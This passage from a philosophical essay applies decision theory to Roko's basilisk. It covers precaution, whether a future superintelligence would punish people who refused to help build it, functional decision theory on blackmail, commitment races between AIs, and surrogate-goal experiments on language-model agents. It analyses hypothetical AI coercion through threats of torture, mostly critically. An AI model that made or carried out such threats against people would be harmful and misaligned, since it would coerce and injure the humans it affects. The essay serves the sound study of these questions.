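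The simplest alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which writers on risk call a *de minimis* rule. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, objects that any threshold is arbitrary, and that guarding against enormous harms was appealing because they matter even when they are very uncertain. The rule also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. With a threshold of 1 in a million, she would take account of a punisher with a probability of 3 in a million. If she described the same possibility as ten different punishers, each with a probability of 3 in 10 million, she would ignore them all.

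Ambiguity adds a problem because a range of probabilities can extend across the threshold. If her best guess for the punisher's probability is 3 in a million and ε is 0.1, the range runs from 2.7 in a million to slightly over 1 in 10. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, she would ignore the punisher if she applied the rule to the lower probability and take it very seriously if she applied it to the upper one.

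**Bounded utility** limits how bad or good any outcome can be. If nothing is more than 100,000 times as bad as the cost of contributing, then a lead of 2 in a million for the punisher is worth at most 0.2 of that cost, and she should refuse. But a bound also makes her nearly indifferent among terrible outcomes. Suppose she treats n years of torture as n/(n + 100) of the worst possible loss. A certain 10,000 years then counts as 0.9901 of the maximum, and a 99 per cent chance of a million years as 0.9899. She would choose the gamble, accepting torture a hundred times as long for a 1 per cent chance of escaping it. The bound also does not help a maxmin chooser who leaves out all other disasters. With an upper probability of 1 in 10, her worst case for refusing is still −10,000, against −1 for contributing.

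Tarsney looks for a principle weaker than maximizing expected utility. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Rejecting dominated options is among the least controversial principles in decision theory. By itself, this principle would not settle the basilisk case, because refusing gives a better chance of losing nothing, while contributing gives a better chance of avoiding torture.

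Tarsney shows that the principle has more force when a person is also uncertain about things her choice doesn't affect, such as how much value the rest of the world contains. He calls this background uncertainty, and adds the background payoff to each option's payoff. With enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected utility can come to dominate its rival. But this takes more background uncertainty when the option's advantage comes from a smaller chance of a more extreme payoff.

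The basilisk model without an opposite punisher shows why. Let F(x) be the probability that the background payoff is at most x. Contributing dominates refusing only if, for every x,

F(x + c) − F(x) ≤ p[F(x + L) − F(x)].

The left side is the chance that the background payoff lies in a band of width c just above x. At the median of the background payoff, the expression in brackets is at most 1/2, so the chance that the background payoff falls within c above the median must be no more than p/2. That is 1 in 2 million if p is 1 in a million, and 1 in 2 trillion if p is 1 in a trillion. Raising L can't relax this limit, so a punisher can't make up for a tiny probability by threatening a larger penalty.

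Background uncertainty of this size is plausible for someone who cares about the total value in the world, which is the case Tarsney has in mind. It is much less plausible for someone worried only about her own punishment, since she has a fair idea of how the rest of her life could go. She may refuse to contribute without violating the principle. Tarsney also assumes precise probabilities, so the result does not directly cover ambiguity sets. One could extend it by requiring dominance under every distribution in the set. Contributing would then fail the test whenever the set included a distribution with no punisher.

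### Is precaution coherent?

A defender of the basilisk argument could abandon expected utility and appeal to the precautionary principle, which prioritizes avoiding catastrophe even when the evidence is poor. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that this principle is incoherent when stated precisely. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, sets out Peterson's two impossibility theorems and extends them.

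The first theorem concerns a strict precautionary principle, under which an act is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and both acts are acceptable if they are equally likely to do so. Peterson's other main condition, covariance, is that an act improves when a better outcome swaps probabilities with a worse, more probable one. Suppose two acts each carry a 1 in 10 chance of torture, which will probably last a year under the first and a thousand years under the second. Both are acceptable under the precautionary principle because the chance of catastrophe is the same, but only the first is acceptable under covariance. The proof needs at least two catastrophes of unequal badness, and a defender of the principle could avoid the result by dropping the clause about equal chances, as Stewart acknowledges.

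Peterson's second theorem concerns a weaker principle, which applies only under these conditions:

- Each act has exactly one catastrophic outcome, and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other.
- Neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely.
- One act is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe.

The more dangerous act is then unacceptable. Stewart's version includes a conflicting assumption, that the more dangerous act is still acceptable in at least one pair that meets these conditions. The two acts in that pair must also have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely. For example, a patient might choose between an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death and a good chance of full recovery, and one with a 1 per cent risk of death and little chance of more than partial recovery. If the first operation is acceptable, and the difference in risk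 is large enough to count as "sufficient", the principle is false.

Critics of Peterson, notably Thomas Boyer-Kassem, replied that his theorems required people to compare any two outcomes, including fatal and nonfatal ones, and so did not apply where precaution matters most. Stewart drops this requirement and assumes only a rule that selects acceptable options from any menu. He counts one event as at least as likely as another only if that holds under every distribution in the set. His results therefore cover both deep uncertainty and incommensurable values. However, the second contradiction now follows almost immediately, because one assumption is the negation of the other. The argument is persuasive because it is hard to believe that no trade-off like the patient's is acceptable.

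Neither theorem rules out maxmin. It ranks options by a single number, their lowest expected utility, so its rankings can't contradict each other, and it violates one of the conflicting conditions. For example, when the set has one member, maxmin is ordinary expected utility, which allows the patient's trade-off and so violates the weaker precautionary principle. Stewart notes that maxmin satisfies that principle in some cases, when the greater chance of catastrophe also gives the more dangerous act the lower minimum. The theorems thus count against treating precaution as an absolute priority, but a person may still use maxmin as a cautious rule.

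The weaker principle would do little to support the basilisk argument anyway. If the opposite punisher is left out, contributing has no catastrophic outcome, so the principle doesn't apply. If it is included, the principle requires the punisher to be more likely than the opposite punisher under every distribution, and this fails when ε is 0.1. Maxmin still favors contributing in that case, by the 0.8 units found earlier.

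Stewart proposes applying maxmin only to the E-admissible options. Contributing and refusing are usually both E-admissible, so the answer is the same as with maxmin alone. Paul Bartha and his coauthors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximizing expected utility. If only refusing can lead to catastrophe, a person who follows this rule should contribute however small the probability of catastrophe, which brings back fanaticism.

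### Where would precaution stop?

Munthe raises a different worry about precaution, which applies whether or not the principle is coherent. Existential risks are so serious that more effort to understand and manage them always seems justified, so each risk acts like a black hole, drawing in all the time and money that people could spend on anything else. He compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager and asks why people who take it seriously don't go to mass.

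The mathematician Olle Häggström answered that Pascal's wager fails because there are many possible gods, that the evidence for existential risks is better, and that he and others recommend only moderate efforts. Munthe replied that there are as many possible ultimate harms as possible gods, so either the argument supports nothing in particular or people should spend everything on the first danger they think of. He added that any standard for good enough evidence would again be arbitrary, and that moderation is what needs justifying.

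Roko's AI, which demanded all of a donor's disposable income, fits this pattern. The basilisk model avoids it only by assuming that a fixed cost buys complete protection. Suppose instead that the punisher's upper probability starts at 1 in 10 and that each unit spent halves it. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the sixteenth unit improves the worst case by about 1.5 and the seventeenth by less than 1, so she should stop at 16. If the penalty were a thousand times worse, she should stop at 26. But if each unit removed a thousandth of the original risk, each would improve the worst case by 100, and she should spend all 1,000. With a finite penalty, precaution has a stopping point, and how soon it comes depends on how fast the returns diminish. Nobody knows how fast they diminish for the basilisk, because nobody knows how much a punisher would demand.

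Munthe suggests two ways to justify a limit. One is to define a "good enough" level of safety that doesn't depend on the size of the threat, beyond which further precautions become much harder to justify. He admits that no one has worked out what that level is. The other, which he finds slightly more promising, is practical. People rarely start open-ended projects, and rarely end those they have started, so they should set the conditions for stopping before they begin. The exact limits may be somewhat arbitrary, provided they work reasonably well. Someone who still feels she should do something about the basilisk could follow this advice by deciding beforehand how much she will spend on the question and when she will drop it.

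## Would a future agent punish, and should one commit to refusing?

People need to take precautions against the basilisk only if some future agent would carry out the threat. Once a superintelligence exists, punishing the people who refused to help build it would use up resources and could not make it exist any sooner. Courts have a reason to punish past crimes because punishment deters later ones, but a superintelligence needs people's help to come into existence only once, so it has no later refusals to deter.

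### Why the incentive objection is not enough

In 2014 Yudkowsky called this lack of incentive the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but he thought the objection depended on causal decision theory. Most arguments for cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also count against the objection, because they imply that a policy can benefit an agent even if the act it requires does not, as with Bob's threat to Alice.

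This only shows that punishing could pay. Whether it does pay depends on how people respond. Let g be the value to the agent of one person's contribution, and k the cost of punishing her if she refuses. Suppose that she contributes with probability y if the agent really would punish her, and with probability z if it is only bluffing. A policy of punishing is then worth yg − (1 − y)k to the agent, and a bluff is worth zg. Punishing is better only if

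(y − z)g > (1 − y)k.

A causal decision theorist choosing after the contributions have come in treats the left side as zero. An agent that follows a logical decision theory may not, but it still needs y to be larger than z, which means the person's choice has to depend on whether the agent would really punish her.

### What a person would have to know

Yudkowsky's other obstacles are, in effect, reasons to think y and z are equal. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Unlike Alice, a person alive today has no program to read. She cannot tell an AI that would punish her from one that would not, so she makes the same choice whichever is coming.

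The agent then does best if people believe its threat but it never carries the threat out. If y equals z, bluffing is better by (1 − y)k, however much the contributions are worth. Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would most like to defect while the other expects cooperation. Two AIs that knew each other very well might overcome the problem, but a human has no reason to try, because knowing the agent that well would only give it a motive to carry out the threat.

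He also wrote that he knew of further obstacles but was withholding them in case someone found a way around them. Nobody else can assess these obstacles, so they add little to the case.

### The case that the threat could work

Some LessWrong users believe that the threat could work on humans anyway. They argue that a person doesn't need to understand most of a superintelligence's mind, because most of it has no bearing on whether it punishes people. Humans can follow the relevant part, which is the argument that agents that punish refusers get more help from people who foresee the punishment, and so are more likely to exist. If the AI decides based on this argument, a person who has followed it has modelled the AI well enough. On this view, the AI can't accept the argument in public and ignore it in private, because a good reason to ignore it would mean that the argument was unsound and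 that the person was wrong to accept it.

That reply is insufficient, because people often accept unsound arguments. Someone who is wrongly convinced contributes as much as someone who is rightly convinced, and the AI can take the contribution without punishing anyone. For y to exceed z, she would have to be less likely to contribute when the argument is unsound, so she would have to be able to detect the flaw.

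A better point in the threat's favor is that y may need to exceed z only slightly. If the agent gains 1,000 units from a contribution and loses 1 unit by punishing, and y is 0.1, the difference has to be only more than 0.0009. The agent could reduce its expected loss further by punishing in only a few of the possible worlds where it exists, and making the punishment severe enough to frighten people anyway. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time to justify taking one box.

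But even if punishing takes few resources, an agent gains nothing from it if actual punishers get no more help than bluffers. They might even get less, because developers who had real evidence that a design would torture people might be less willing to build it.

Defenders also point out that the basilisk still disturbs some people who know all the standard objections. This is evidence that such a threat can influence people, but not that an agent has to carry it out to have that influence, because a bluff would frighten the same people.

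Other superintelligences might also discourage punishment. An AI that tortured people could provoke a more benevolent AI into attacking it, or lose the chance to cooperate with it. If the punisher lost a millionth of its resources this way on average, its policy of punishing would have to raise its chances of existing by a comparable amount to be worthwhile. AIs might settle on a general norm against threats. The defenders answer that such a norm might protect only agents capable of bargaining over it, and that humans might have no more say in it than farm animals have in human agreements.

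This shows that the second premise of the basilisk argument needs a connection between human choices and the AI's actual policy, which nobody has demonstrated. It doesn't rule out a punisher, so a person who is uncertain about the connection may still include one in her ambiguity set, and then she has to decide how to respond to it.

### Refusing as a policy

An agent that threatens people to get something from them has no reason to threaten someone it knows will refuse. This suggests that a threat differs from other dangers in that the agent would not do the harmful thing if it expected the person to ignore the threat.

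Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to both herself and her victim if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she sends the letter. A functional decision theorist asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned "refuse" in response to such a letter. The blackmailer would probably have predicted the refusal and left her alone, so the functional decision theorist refuses and rarely receives a letter.

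Whether functional decision theory recommends refusing depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. If this happens 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded, so a functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter. If it happens more than 0.1 per cent of the time, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average and she pays.

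### When refusing wins

The earlier basilisk model assumed that a person's choice doesn't affect the probability of meeting a punisher. To cover agents that react to her policy, the model needs four probabilities:

- u is the probability of an unconditional punisher, which punishes refusers whatever it expected them to do.
- s is the probability of a selective punisher, which threatens only people it expects to yield.
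- e is the selective punisher's error rate, the chance that it takes a firm refuser for someone who would yield.
- a is the probability of an opposite punisher, which harms people who contributed.

As before, contributing costs c and any punishment costs L. The expected utilities are:

- Contribute: −c − aL
- Refuse: −(u + s·e)L

Refusing therefore wins exactly when

L(u + s·e − a) < c.

The error rate is how often a superintelligence would mistake a firm refuser for someone who nearly gave in. Looking back, it could see that the person refused, but it would have to work out whether she was someone a threat could have swayed.

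Suppose that c is 1 and L is 1,000,000, that u and a are zero, and that s and e are both 1 in 1,000. A refuser then has a 1 in a million chance of punishment, so refusing and contributing both have an expected loss of 1. If the selective punisher punished every refuser, the expected loss from refusing would be 1,000. Small changes to the probabilities can break the tie in either direction:

| u | s | e | a | Loss from refusing | Loss from contributing | Better option |
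|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 1 | Contribute |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 10.1 | 1 | Contribute |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 | 11 | Refuse |

Refusing works best against an agent that judges people accurately. This is a problem for a defender of the basilisk, whose argument requires an AI that understands people well enough for its policy to influence them before the AI exists. The same ability would help the AI recognize a firm refuser. A defender could reply that the records of a person's life may be too incomplete to show whether she ever wavered, and that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic.

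A person with an ambiguity set can use the upper value of each probability in the formula as a cautious approximation. If refusing is still the better choice, it is also better under maxmin, because these values can only overstate the danger of refusing. If contributing is better, she needs to check further, since the upper values may come from different distributions that can't all be true.

For example, suppose her best guess is the one that produced the tie, but she allows a 1 in 10 chance that her guesses about which agents will exist are worthless. The error rate stays at 1 in 1,000. The upper values are then 0.1 for u, 0.1009 for s and 0.1 for a, so the formula favors contributing by 99.9. But no single distribution gives both the unconditional and the selective punisher their highest probability. The true worst cases are −100,000.9 for refusing and −100,001 for contributing, so maxmin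 favors refusing by 0.1.

### Agents that punish refusers anyway

A maxmin chooser may worry most about unconditional punishers. If she allows their probability to reach 1 in 10 and leaves out opposite punishers, the worst case of refusing is −100,000, and committing to refuse doesn't improve it. Refusing can remove an agent's reason for making a threat, but an unconditional punisher would punish people who refused anyway.

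It is hard to say why an agent would punish people even if it had always expected them to refuse. It couldn't be doing so to get their contributions. It may want revenge, think that refusers deserve to suffer, or have a badly written program. The basilisk argument doesn't make any of these explanations more likely, because it predicts punishment on the grounds that a policy of punishing is supposed to get people to contribute.

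The best reason for thinking opposite punishers less likely than punishers was that AIs with almost any goal would benefit if people had helped to create them. That is a reason to raise s but not u, because an agent that would punish people even when it gained nothing isn't punishing to get that benefit. To justify a high u, a defender has to explain why an AI would be more likely to resent people who refused than people who gambled with everyone's lives by contributing.

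The distinction can reverse an earlier result. With best guesses of 3 in a million for the punisher and 1 in a million for its opposite, and a 1 in 10 chance that these guesses are worthless, contributing was better than refusing by 0.8 under maxmin. If the whole 3 in a million is the probability of selective punishers with an error rate of 1 in 10, a refuser's best guess of her chance of punishment falls to 0.3 in a million. The worst cases become −100,000.27 for refusing and −100,001.9 for contributing, so refusing is better by 1.63.

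### Racing to commit

An agent might have a strategic reason to punish even firm refusers, because sparing people who had committed to refusing would give others a reason to commit too. Suppose that 100 people hear of the threat and 10 contribute, and that each contribution gives the agent 10 units while each punishment uses up 1. If the agent punishes all 90 refusers, it gains 10 units overall. If only 9 people contributed, punishing the other 91 would leave it with a loss of 1 unit, so it would do better to make no threat.

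Sparing the 90 refusers would raise the agent's gain to 100 if nobody else changed their mind. Punishing them is better only if sparing them would lead all 10 contributors to refuse as well. But if each punishment reduced the agent's gain by only 0.01, punishing the refusers would be better even if sparing them would lose just one contributor. This kind of threat is therefore more plausible when the agent loses little by punishing. One person can do little about it by refusing alone, because the agent stops benefiting from the threat only if almost everyone refuses.

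Each side now has a reason to make its commitment before the other does. The payoffs for one person and one agent, with the person's first, are:

| | Agent punishes refusers | Agent never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields to threats | −1, +10 | 0, 0 |
| Person refuses all threats | −1,000,000, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the agent can commit to punishing and the person learns of this before choosing her policy, she yields. If she can commit to refusing and the agent learns of this before choosing its policy, it does best never to punish. If both commit without knowing about each other, they end up in the bottom left cell, the worst outcome for both.

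*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the race to commit first as a general danger for agents that care only about the consequences of their choices. Such agents are bullies, because they make threats whenever the victim seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are sufficiently worried about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. If both throw away their wheels at once, they crash.

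"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, not to chronological order. A person today lives long before any superintelligence, but she could still lose the race if she correctly predicted its commitment before making her own. If she can't predict it, she is much harder to coerce, which is another reason to think human ignorance offers some protection.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AIs both commit early to punishing bullies. Each regards demands that exceed its standard of fair bargaining as bullying, but their standards differ slightly. Years later they meet and go to war over the difference. A person who resolves to refuse blackmail but accept fair trades has the same difficulty, because she needs a definition of "fair" before she knows who else will be bargaining. The post recommends thinking more before committing,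 but it also explains that agents might not do so because each can gain by going first, even though each would benefit if they all waited.

It isn't clear that capable AIs would fall into this trap. Kokotajlo presents the argument as uncertain, and one objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into such commitments wouldn't be capable enough to be dangerous. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent could avoid being influenced by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

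### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

The recommendation to refuse depends heavily on functional decision theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report. His main example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that nothing like this will ever happen to her again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Under the theory, she should refuse because people who refuse rarely face blackmail, but she already faces it and can no longer avoid it.

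Schwarz admits that he can't prove this from premises the theory's defenders would accept. He also agrees that agents known to refuse will face less blackmail over their lifetimes. But he denies that this makes refusing rational, because once the letter has arrived, someone who pays does far better than someone who refuses. An engineer designing an agent might reasonably prefer one that refuses, but that would also depend on the environment, since someone could punish agents for using functional decision theory.

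In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a refuser could never receive the letter if the predictor were perfect, and that with an imperfect predictor, refusing does well more often than badly. Schwarz replied that average success across a population of selfish agents was the wrong test. He preferred to ask which theory does better in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose.

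Another defense, which a reader quoted from LessWrong, is that a person holding the letter can't be sure she is the real victim. She might be the blackmailer's model of the victim, and the model's answer determines whether the real victim gets a letter. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

A third reader objected that the theory recommends paying the $1 if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed, but said it still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin costs $100,000, for instance, the theory recommends paying when the error rate is above 1 in 100,000 and refusing when it is below. So the disagreement remains, but only over blackmailers who are almost never wrong.

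Schwarz's other example, which involves no blackmail, concerns a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under the theory he should have children. A causal decision theorist would have none and be happier. Commenters objected that the father's situation couldn't really have been the same, and that the comparison gives the two theories different possible payoffs. Schwarz maintained that the man needs only some reason to believe the situations are similar, and asked for a proper calculation showing that the theory avoids this result.

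He also proposes making agents resist blackmail by changing what they care about. Someone with enough pride would rather suffer than give in, so they can refuse without abandoning causal decision theory. In the basilisk model, if the expected loss is 10 from refusing and 1 from contributing, a person who values not giving in at more than 9 units should refuse.

These objections weaken the case for refusing the basilisk less than they weaken functional decision theory in general. Schwarz's victim has a letter and faces certain ruin, while a person thinking about the basilisk has only an argument that a threat might exist. The superintelligence would also come after her choice, so her conduct could help cause its judgment of her. If it spares people whose records show they firmly refused, even a causal decision theorist can count this as an effect of refusing, and the formula above then applies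 to causal decision theorists as well.

### What the proofs cover

In 2010, Yudkowsky recommended ignoring acausal blackmail and called this policy part of an obvious equilibrium, but he acknowledged that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing only its own policy. In the table of payoffs above, one equilibrium is for the person to refuse all threats and the agent never to punish. Another is for the person to yield and the agent to punish refusal, because the person would lose 999,999 by refusing and the agent would lose 10 by giving up its threat.

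More powerful forms of commitment don't settle which equilibrium the agents will reach. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes folk theorems showing that, in several commitment frameworks, agents can reach any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The person in the table can guarantee herself −1 by contributing, so such a result would allow her to end up with either −1 or 0. It would show that refusing can be stable, but not that she should expect it.

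The order in which agents commit can determine the outcome. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) shows that in games where some agents can bind themselves irrevocably, such an agent can sometimes coerce the others with a threat. In its example, another agent can respond with its own threat if it commits first, but not if it has to commit last. This supports the basic concern about commitment races, though the games don't include a person trying to predict an agent that nobody has built.

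Yudkowsky and Soares did not prove that functional decision theory gives the best response to blackmail. They claim that it does at least as well as its rivals in all "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on which theory it uses, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Applying the theory also requires a map of everything that depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, and they give no general method for drawing one. In the blackmail example, they assume that the blackmailer's decision depends on the victim's policy. If the blackmailer had irrevocably committed to sending the letter whatever she predicted, refusing would no longer prevent the letter, and the theory would recommend paying.

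*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves an optimality result for a theory it calls PDT, assuming that agents' models are correct and that an agent's decision theory affects the agent's payoff only through the acts the theory recommends. A punisher that chose its victims by their decision theory would violate the second assumption, and nobody has a model of superintelligences that is known to satisfy the first. Philosophers also still defend causal decision theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls functional decision theory an interesting alternative but argues that taking both boxes is still correct in the standard Newcomb problem.

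Other researchers have recently looked for ways to make threats less harmful without settling whether to yield to them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements that replace a game with one that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes for everyone. In one version of Chicken, such an agreement cuts each player's loss from a crash from 9 units to 2. The players don't have to predict who would have swerved, but they must make binding commitments together before they play, which a person can't do with an AI that doesn't exist.

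A related idea is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about as much as its owner cares about the real target of a threat. A blackmailer can then threaten to burn $100 instead of spending $100 on attacking the owner's business. If the threat fails and the blackmailer carries it out, the owner loses nothing. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this on language models with 101 scenarios. Additional training worked much better than a simple prompt, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one and responds to that. The experiments measured whether models reacted in the same way to both threats, so they don't show whether giving in or refusing is rational.

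Formal proofs about programs that can read each other's code come closest to Alice and Bob's situation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines a program with the rule "defect if my cooperation implies your defection". Earlier researchers had stated that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates, but the paper proves that it defects against every program if it can search for long enough proofs.

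This happens because the program's rule refers to its own behavior. The program searches for a proof that either it or its opponent will defect, and defects if it finds one. Since a proof of its own defection would be enough, it can prove that if its defection is provable, it will defect. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements of this form, its defection is then provable, so it finds the proof and defects. It therefore defects against harmless and hostile opponents alike, even though the rule sounds like sensible protection against exploitation when stated in plain English. A rule such as "refuse if giving in would reward a threat" could also behave unexpectedly when written as a program, so an informal argument for refusing is no substitute for a proof.

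## Commit now or decide later?

A person who thinks she should contribute can do so now. Binding herself helps only if part of the contribution is due later, when she may have changed her mind. Someone who has a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule seldom needs to bind herself, unless a predictor reacts to the commitment. The best plan she can make today covers any news she might receive, and she will still want to follow it when the news comes. Economists call this dynamic consistency. It can fail under maxmin, which gives a defender of the basilisk argument some support for the sixth premise, that binding oneself now is better than deciding later.

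### A change of mind at the urn

Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how it fails. As in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example about sunk costs, a person wins $100 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, she is told so and then bets on red or black, again for $100. Under maxmin she plans to bet on black, because she would then win if the ball is either black or yellow.

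She then hears that the ball isn't yellow. The usual way to update an ambiguity set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. If n of the 60 balls are black, the chance of black is now n/(30 + n) and the chance of red is 30/(30 + n), where n can be anything from 0 to 60. Her lowest expected winnings are:

| | Before the announcement | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
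| Bet on black | $66.67 | $0 |

She switches to red. Black appealed to her at first because extra yellow balls would make up for any shortage of black ones, and the announcement removes that protection.

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) uses an urn like this to explain why a bettor may want to bind herself. If she foresees the switch, the game is worth only $33.33 to her beforehand. It would be worth $66.67 if she could bind herself to bet on black, so she should be willing to pay up to $33.33 for a way to do so.

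### The same reversal with punishers

A similar reversal can occur in the basilisk model. In the earlier case, the person's best guesses were 3 in a million for the punisher and 1 in a million for its opposite, with a 1 in 10 chance that these guesses were worthless. Suppose contributions are due next year, and before then she will learn which of twenty teams has won a research prize. Her best guess is that the teams are equally likely to win and that the result has nothing to do with punishers.

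Before the result, maxmin favors contributing by 0.8 units. Afterwards it favors refusing, whichever team has won. The chance that her guess is worthless covers every possibility, including a strong link between this team's victory and a punisher. Her best guess gave this result a probability of only 1 in 20, so the result counts in favor of any distribution that made it certain. When she updates every distribution, the largest weight on the worthless part rises from 0.1 to

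0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

Contributing was better only while this weight was below 0.5, so refusing is now better by 0.38 units. She would therefore give up to 0.8 units today to commit herself to contributing next year.

This is probably the best case for the sixth premise, but her own best guess is that the news that changes her mind is irrelevant. Many people would see that as a fault in how she updates and try to correct it before signing anything.

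Committing to follow a coin toss would be worth far more to her. On the same assumptions, contributing only on heads improves her worst case from −100,001.9 to −50,002.3, a gain of 49,999.6 units. But if the coin lands tails, she faces the original choice again, and maxmin favors contributing, so she gets this gain only if she binds herself beforehand to refuse on tails.

### Planning around one's later choices

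A person could also take her future choices as given instead of binding herself. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed that she choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, an approach economists call consistent planning. Suppose she can swap the urn game for a safe alternative that pays $50 if the ball isn't yellow and $100 if it is. The game would be better if she were going to bet on black, but she knows she will bet on red, so she takes the alternative, which guarantees her at least $50.

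Siniscalchi shows that a consistent planner's preferences today among whole decision problems reveal what she expects to do later, so economists don't need to describe her, as they often do, as several selves playing a game against each other. For example, she would prefer to have red removed from her later options, but she places no value on having black available alongside red.

Consistent planning can lead her to refuse free information. Given the choice, she would bet before the announcement rather than after it. Siniscalchi thinks this is reasonable because avoiding the news also commits her by limiting what she can do later.

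It can also cost her money for certain, as in an example adapted from *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013). A person can take a ticket that pays $1, plus another $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is exactly 1/3 however many balls are black, so the ticket is worth $34.33.

Alternatively, she can watch the coin first and then bet. After heads she can bet on red or black, and after tails on red or yellow. A bet on black or yellow comes with a $2 bonus, win or lose. If she bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she would get $1 more than the ticket pays, whatever happens. But once the coin has landed, the worst-case expected payoff is $2 for black or yellow and $33.33 for red. She foresees that she would choose red, so she takes the ticket and gives up a guaranteed $1.

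A consistent planner in the prize example expects to refuse after the announcement, so she doesn't plan to contribute. She would still buy a way to commit herself to contributing if somebody offered her one.

### Changing the set or the way of updating

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, found which ambiguity sets rule out these reversals. Any distribution can be split into probabilities for the next piece of news and probabilities for everything else given that news. A set is rectangular if taking the first part from one member and the second part from others, in any combination, always gives another member of the set. They proved that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the person updates every distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

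The set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. If all 60 unknown balls are black, the ball can't be yellow. If none are black, red is certain once she hears that the ball isn't yellow. Combining the zero chance of yellow from the first case with the certainty of red from the second gives a distribution in which red is certain from the start, although only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Adding this and the other missing combinations makes the set rectangular, but the worst case for "black or yellow" then falls to $0, while "red or yellow" stays at $33.33. She now plans to bet on red and sticks to it, so she no longer has the preference that Ellsberg's example illustrates.

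Epstein and Schneider get the same result with a narrower range for the unknown colors. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings but natural in many others, particularly where people form beliefs one step at a time. They also distinguish the distributions a person thinks possible from the set she uses for choosing, which can be larger. She can use the larger set without believing that every ball might be red.

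In the prize example, making the set rectangular raises the punisher's upper probability from about 0.1 to 0.69 before any team has won. Maxmin then favors refusing from the start, and a commitment to contribute has no value. Whether the set is rectangular also depends on what news she expects. With the same beliefs about punishers, she should contribute if she expects no announcement but refuse if she expects to hear about the prize.

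*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps the original set of distributions and changes the updating rule. After the news, the person applies Bayes' rule only to some of the distributions, chosen so that her plan remains the best option. If yellow pays $100 and she planned to bet on black, she keeps the distributions with at least 30 black balls. If yellow pays nothing and she planned to bet on red, she keeps those with at most 30. She follows her plan in both cases, but her beliefs about the urn now depend on which bet she had planned.

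Hanany and Klibanoff accept this and show that dynamically consistent updating must depend on the choice problem in some such way. Their rule would let a person who had planned to contribute keep to her plan after the prize announcement. But she would have to disregard some distributions because they count against the plan, which seems a poor reason to stop taking them seriously.

### Resolute choice and infra-Bayesianism

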